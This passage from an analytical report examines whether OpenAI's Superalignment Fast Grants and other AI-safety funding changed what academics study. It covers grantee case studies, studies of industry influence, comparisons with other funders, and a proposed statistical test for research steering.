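where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The inner weights $w_i$ are random and never change, so training adjusts only the outer weights $a_i$. The weak teacher has a small number of units, $m$, and the strong student has many more. The student learns only from the teacher's labels, but it can still end up more accurate than the teacher. It has to stop training early, before it fits the teacher's mistakes as well.

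The student in this experiment had no earlier training, so its size alone was enough to produce the effect. Medvedev and colleagues also proved limits on how far such a student can improve on its teacher. Their work took almost no computing power, and it makes OpenAI's original result look less specific to GPT-4.

Of the four, Li came closest to changing direction, since he took up a question that OpenAI had posed. But he was already working on generalization, and he applied his existing methods to the question.

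**Yu Meng.** For each year from 2018 to 2023, Meng's *Publications* list has at least one title containing "weakly supervised," "weak supervision" or a close variant. Weak supervision means training a model on cheap or unreliable labels instead of careful human ones. In 2022 and 2023 he also used language models to generate training data.

His $200,000 project covered much the same subjects. According to the University of Virginia, he would study how AI can learn from incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labeled data, and compare training data from people with data from AI. He presented this as preparation for superintelligence. It seems to be existing work with a new label, though the project also included a newer question about how training should change as human knowledge grows.

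Meng's topics did then change, but the shift was already under way when he received the grant. His publication list has no title on weak supervision in 2024 or early 2025, and he now describes his recent work as improving models' reasoning, factual accuracy and fit with human preferences. *SimPO* (2024), which presents a simpler method for training a model on pairs of better and worse answers, came out in May 2024, about a month after the awards. He wrote it with Danqi Chen of Princeton, whose group he had visited as a doctoral student. He had also co-written a paper on how well language models judge other models' answers. It was for a conference whose submission deadline fell in September 2023, before OpenAI announced the grants.

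Chien-Ju Ho models how people behave and uses the models to design algorithms and incentives, according to the Washington University in St. Louis page *Chien-Ju Ho*. In 2019 he published work on how an algorithm can learn from biased human feedback, a problem close to that of weak supervisors.

Ballard's *Can weak human supervision train superhuman models?* describes Ho's $133,000 project, which used chess. Machines already play chess better than any person, and there are many records of games by players of every standard. Ho's preliminary results suggested that when data are scarce, a model learns more from weak players' games than from strong players', possibly because weak players reach a wider range of positions. Ho already had these results when the university announced the award, so he had either started earlier or done a quick pilot study for the application.

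The bibliography *Chien-Ju Ho*, which runs to 2025, lists no later title on chess or weak-to-strong generalization. It lists papers on how people think when they train AI, how people's beliefs about an AI system affect their work with it, and how to collect better judgments from online workers. Ho had studied similar topics for years. The chess work looks like a side project, and Ho's other research seems to have continued unchanged, although a paper on the chess work could still appear.

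**Philip Torr's group.** Torr specializes in computer vision and machine learning at Oxford. In his Future of Life Institute profile, *Philip Torr*, he gives the robustness and certification of AI systems as his main safety interest. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), however, says the grant would fund doctoral student Constantin Venhoff's research agenda in interpretability.

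Venhoff's own ideas formed the core of the proposal, so OpenAI does not seem to have changed what he wanted to study, though it may have determined whether he could study it. A doctoral student without funding often has to join a supervisor's existing project, which in a group known for vision and robustness might have been on another topic. Neither selection nor steering describes this kind of influence very well, because the researcher's interests stay the same while the field gains someone it might otherwise have lost.

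Torr had plenty of other support. The acknowledgments of *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) list his publicly funded fellowship and a chair from the Royal Academy of Engineering. In 2025 he won a fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, with which he aims to build an AI system that can work alongside people, according to Balliol College's *Old Member awarded prestigious AI2050 Senior Fellowship* (2025). Christian Schroeder de Witt, who co-supervises Venhoff, won one in the same round, according to the University of Oxford's *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship*. Eric Schmidt's money may therefore have reached this group twice.

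| Grantee | Topics before the award | Funded project | Topics since | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Optimization and generalization theory | Weak-to-strong theory | Weak-to-strong theory, among others | New problem in the same field |
| Meng | Weak supervision, generated training data | Learning from imperfect labels | Preference training, reasoning, efficiency | Relabeled; later shift had already begun |
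| Ho | Human behavior and learning from people | Weak human supervision in chess | Human behavior and learning from people | Mostly unchanged |
| Torr's group | Vision, robustness | A student's work on interpretability | Interpretability alongside several other projects | New person, no clear change for Torr |

A grant acknowledgment can make the funder look more important than it was. For example, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by a group outside these four, acknowledges partial support from an OpenAI Fast Grant, alongside support from the US National Science Foundation and a federal graduate fellowship. It came out in May 2024. Few people write a theory paper in a month, so the researchers had probably started before they knew they had won. They may still have started because of the grant call or OpenAI's own paper.

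### Why four cases are too few

None of the four clearly switched topics to get OpenAI's money, but that is weak evidence about the other 46 awards. If a third of all grantees had switched, the chance that four picked at random would include no switcher is $(2/3)^4$, or about 20 percent.

These four are not a random sample. Their universities chose to publicize them, and a press office has good reason to stress how well a grant fits a professor's record. Three had already published many papers, which makes their careers easy to trace but probably also made them less likely to change topics for a grant. Graduate students had less existing work to give up, so OpenAI's student fellows were the most likely to change topics, but the company does not appear to have published a list of them.

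Titles are also a crude way to measure a change of topic. A researcher can keep the same title words while asking a different question, or adopt fashionable words for the same experiment. Someone would have to read the proposals to tell a change of topic from a change of wording.

### The applicants OpenAI turned down

The roughly 2,650 unsuccessful applicants may also have changed their plans. The call reached people well outside OpenAI's usual circle. The University of Nairobi's *Super alignment Fast Grants*, for example, relayed the company's invitation to researchers who wanted to work on alignment for the first time.

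If each unsuccessful proposal took one week to write, the applicants together spent about 50 working years thinking about how their skills might apply to alignment. Some would have used that time to present existing plans as alignment research, and others would have designed a new project but dropped it when they were rejected. The programs changed what an unsuccessful applicant studied only if the applicant designed a new project and continued with it after the rejection.

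Researchers also took up OpenAI's topic before the company announced any grant winners. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a study from February 2024, the month applications closed, in which Jianyuan Guo and colleagues applied the idea to computer vision. The paper also cites later work on reasoning, debate and the effects of misleading patterns in training data. The topic was still active in October 2026, when *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) returned to the simple networks that Li and Arora had studied.

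The grants alone cannot explain most of this growth, because there were only 50 and OpenAI spread them over several topics. The paper may have contributed more, because it gave other researchers a clear problem, a way to score progress and free code. OpenAI published it on the same day as the call for proposals, so nobody can tell from the timing of later papers whether researchers were responding to the paper or the call.

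### Studies of industry influence

Several studies have looked at what technology companies' money does to AI research in general. They measure rather different things.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined how computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had funded their research. Among those whose funding they could establish, more than half had received money from large technology companies. They compared this with the tobacco industry's support for friendly scientists and argued that such funding can influence the questions academics ask. Their count does not show what the professors would have studied without the money, and the comparison with tobacco is an argument by analogy.

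Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), measured the companies' share of the whole field:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who went into industry | 21 percent (2004) | About 70 percent (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22 percent (2000) | 38 percent (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11 percent (2010) | 96 percent (2021) |

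They attributed the change to industry's advantage in computing power, data and people. On this account, companies can influence what academics study without paying them, because companies build the models that everyone else studies. Any effect of a $10 million grant program would be small by comparison.

The newest of these studies, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025), compares industry-funded papers with others in a sample of about 49,800 from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers rose from under 2 percent of the total in 2015 to over 11 percent in 2020. From 2018 to 2022, 12 percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly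 cited one another.

That last finding could be because company money drew academics into a shared set of topics, or because companies simply funded the best-known groups, who already read each other's work. Either could also explain the citation gap.

The data also stop in 2022, before every grant program discussed here began. The two earlier studies cover even earlier years. None of the three separates safety research from other AI research, or gifts for alignment work from gifts for better speech recognition. Any such count would also often miss papers that used free credits, because some developers, including OpenAI, do not require an acknowledgment.

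The interviews by Bucknall and Trager come closer to showing steering, but they are about access to models and not about grants.

### Critical research on free credits

At least some papers that acknowledge developers' support criticize developers' methods. For example, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) thanks OpenAI for API credits and criticizes a method that OpenAI and its competitors all use. Such papers should be rare if the support made academics reluctant to criticize developers.

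Their subject is the freedom that annotators, human or AI, have in deciding which of two answers is better. Suppose a tired patient asks a chatbot for advice. One principle favors accuracy, another favors sending the patient to a doctor, and a third favors reducing anxiety. An annotator who picks an answer has ranked these principles, but the training data record only the choice.

The researchers took two public sets of such choices and worked out which answer each principle would favor. They could then see how annotators had ranked the principles, and found that annotators frequently chose an answer against the principles for no apparent reason. The team also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, whose choices differed considerably from people's. They warned of "alignment-washing," in which a training process gives a false impression of ethical compliance.

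OpenAI's credits evidently did not prevent this paper. But it criticizes standard practice across the industry, which a company may tolerate more easily than an accusation about one of its own products. A published paper also cannot show how many people decided against writing one. The suspensions that Longpre and colleagues described would discourage such work more than the source of the credits would.

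Academics also had their own reasons to study what developers wanted. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces the central idea to semi-supervised learning, weak supervision and self-training, all established fields long before OpenAI's experiment.

### Money from other funders

Other funders also paid for academic safety research, and often gave more than the developers did. In January 2024, while OpenAI was still taking applications, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a longtime funder of AI safety, recommended $1 million over two years for one group at Harvard, according to Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*. The group, led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, would study whether language models form internal pictures of their users and themselves. OpenAI's only known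 Superalignment payment to Harvard was $518,000.

| Funder | Recipient or program | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | Alignment of superhuman AI |
| Open Philanthropy | FAR.AI's grant program | $12 million | AI safety, by nomination |
| Open Philanthropy | University of Oxford | $5.4 million | Technical work on AI governance |
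| Schmidt Sciences | 27 projects | $10 million | Basic science of AI safety |
| UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mathematical safety guarantees and related work |

The Oxford grant was $5,423,018, more than all 14 payments in OpenAI's 2024 tax record combined (Good Ventures, *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*). Schmidt Sciences' awards averaged about $370,000, based on figures in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025). The British program is the largest in the table, and nine teams were to work on one of its technical areas (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

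Researchers who wanted to study safety could therefore seek funding from several sources, which weakens the case that developers' money was decisive, at least for anyone whose work also appealed to a philanthropist. Developers' money was probably more important for people whom philanthropists would not have considered. *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI's page on its program, describes a process open only to researchers nominated by trusted experts, while OpenAI let anyone apply.

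Philanthropists also steer research, sometimes openly. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 over four years to Princeton so that two of Elad Hazan's doctoral students could explore moving from optimization algorithms to AI alignment. This is a much clearer attempt to steer research than anything in the four OpenAI cases, because the funder named both the old topic and the new one in advance.

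The sources of influence are hard to separate. FAR.AI gave Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley a grant to use weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman systems in games such as chess and Go. Open Philanthropy paid for the grant, but OpenAI had named the problem. A developer can thus influence academic research without funding it, by publishing a problem that other funders find convincing.

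### Other reasons for the same shift

Academic interest in language model safety would almost certainly have grown after 2022 without developer grants. ChatGPT showed that language models could do many tasks, and researchers in neighboring fields had to decide what that meant for their own work. Meng's career fits this explanation well. He had spent years finding ways to classify text with few labels, which a good language model can now often do from a short instruction. It made sense for him to move to training language models whether or not OpenAI funded him.

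The cost of computing is another strong candidate for explaining changes in what academics study. If only companies can afford to train the largest models, academics will look for questions that need less hardware. They can test finished models through an API, adjust small open ones, or prove theorems. Each of these also fits at least one developer program. A university that moved into black-box evaluation because it had no money for computing would look the same as one that did so in response to the AI Safety Fund's call.

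These explanations lead to different predictions. If the success of language models caused the shift, it should appear at about the same time among researchers who never applied for grants or model access. If computing costs caused it, groups with little hardware should have changed their research the most, mainly towards methods that need little computing. If developers' grants caused it, the change should be concentrated among applicants, on the topics listed in the calls for proposals, and soon after those calls appeared.

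On present evidence, the success of language models probably explains most of the general shift towards studying them, and computing costs probably explain much of the choice of method. The best case for developers' influence concerns one topic, weak-to-strong generalization, which became a distinct area of academic study because OpenAI defined it. Even there, OpenAI's paper may have had more effect than its funding.

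### How to test for steering

A good test would compare applicants whose proposals scored just above the funding cutoff with those whose proposals scored just below it, since these proposals are usually very similar in quality. If the two groups later work on different topics, the money is a likely reason.

Researchers would need the scores, the proposals and each applicant's papers from the two years before the call and at least two years after. Readers who did not know who had won would classify the papers by topic. They would also compare each proposal with the applicant's earlier work to see how many applicants had relabeled an existing plan.

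The main difficulty is the small number of awards. Suppose 40 percent of winners and 20 percent of near misses later work mainly on one of the funder's topics. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 18 points, so the study could barely detect it. Adding the 11 projects in the AI Safety Fund's second round, the 60 in the Alignment Project and 71 near misses would reduce the margin to about 11 points. The Alignment Project is especially suitable because AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and turned down 41 of them after a full review.

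This comparison would measure only what the award did. Both groups had read the call and written a proposal, so any change the call caused would be the same in each and would cancel out. To estimate that effect, researchers would need a third group of similar academics who never applied:

$$\text{effect of the call} = \Delta_{\text{unfunded applicants}} - \Delta_{\text{non-applicants}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the share of a group's papers on the named topics. If that share rose from 10 to 30 percent among unfunded applicants and from 10 to 22 percent in the comparison group, the estimate would be 20 minus 12, or 8 percentage points. The success of language models would affect both groups, so the subtraction would remove most of its effect. But people who apply may already be planning to change topics, which would make the call look more influential than it was. Differences in when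 researchers heard about the call could help address this problem, because some university offices circulate a call within days and others take weeks, and that delay has little to do with what their researchers want to study.

The effect of credits would be easier to test. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, and surely more of them are good than it wants to fund. It could choose among the acceptable ones by lottery, so that winners and losers differed only by chance. Within a year or two, researchers could see whether the winners published more about safety, or the same amount but with more of it about Claude.
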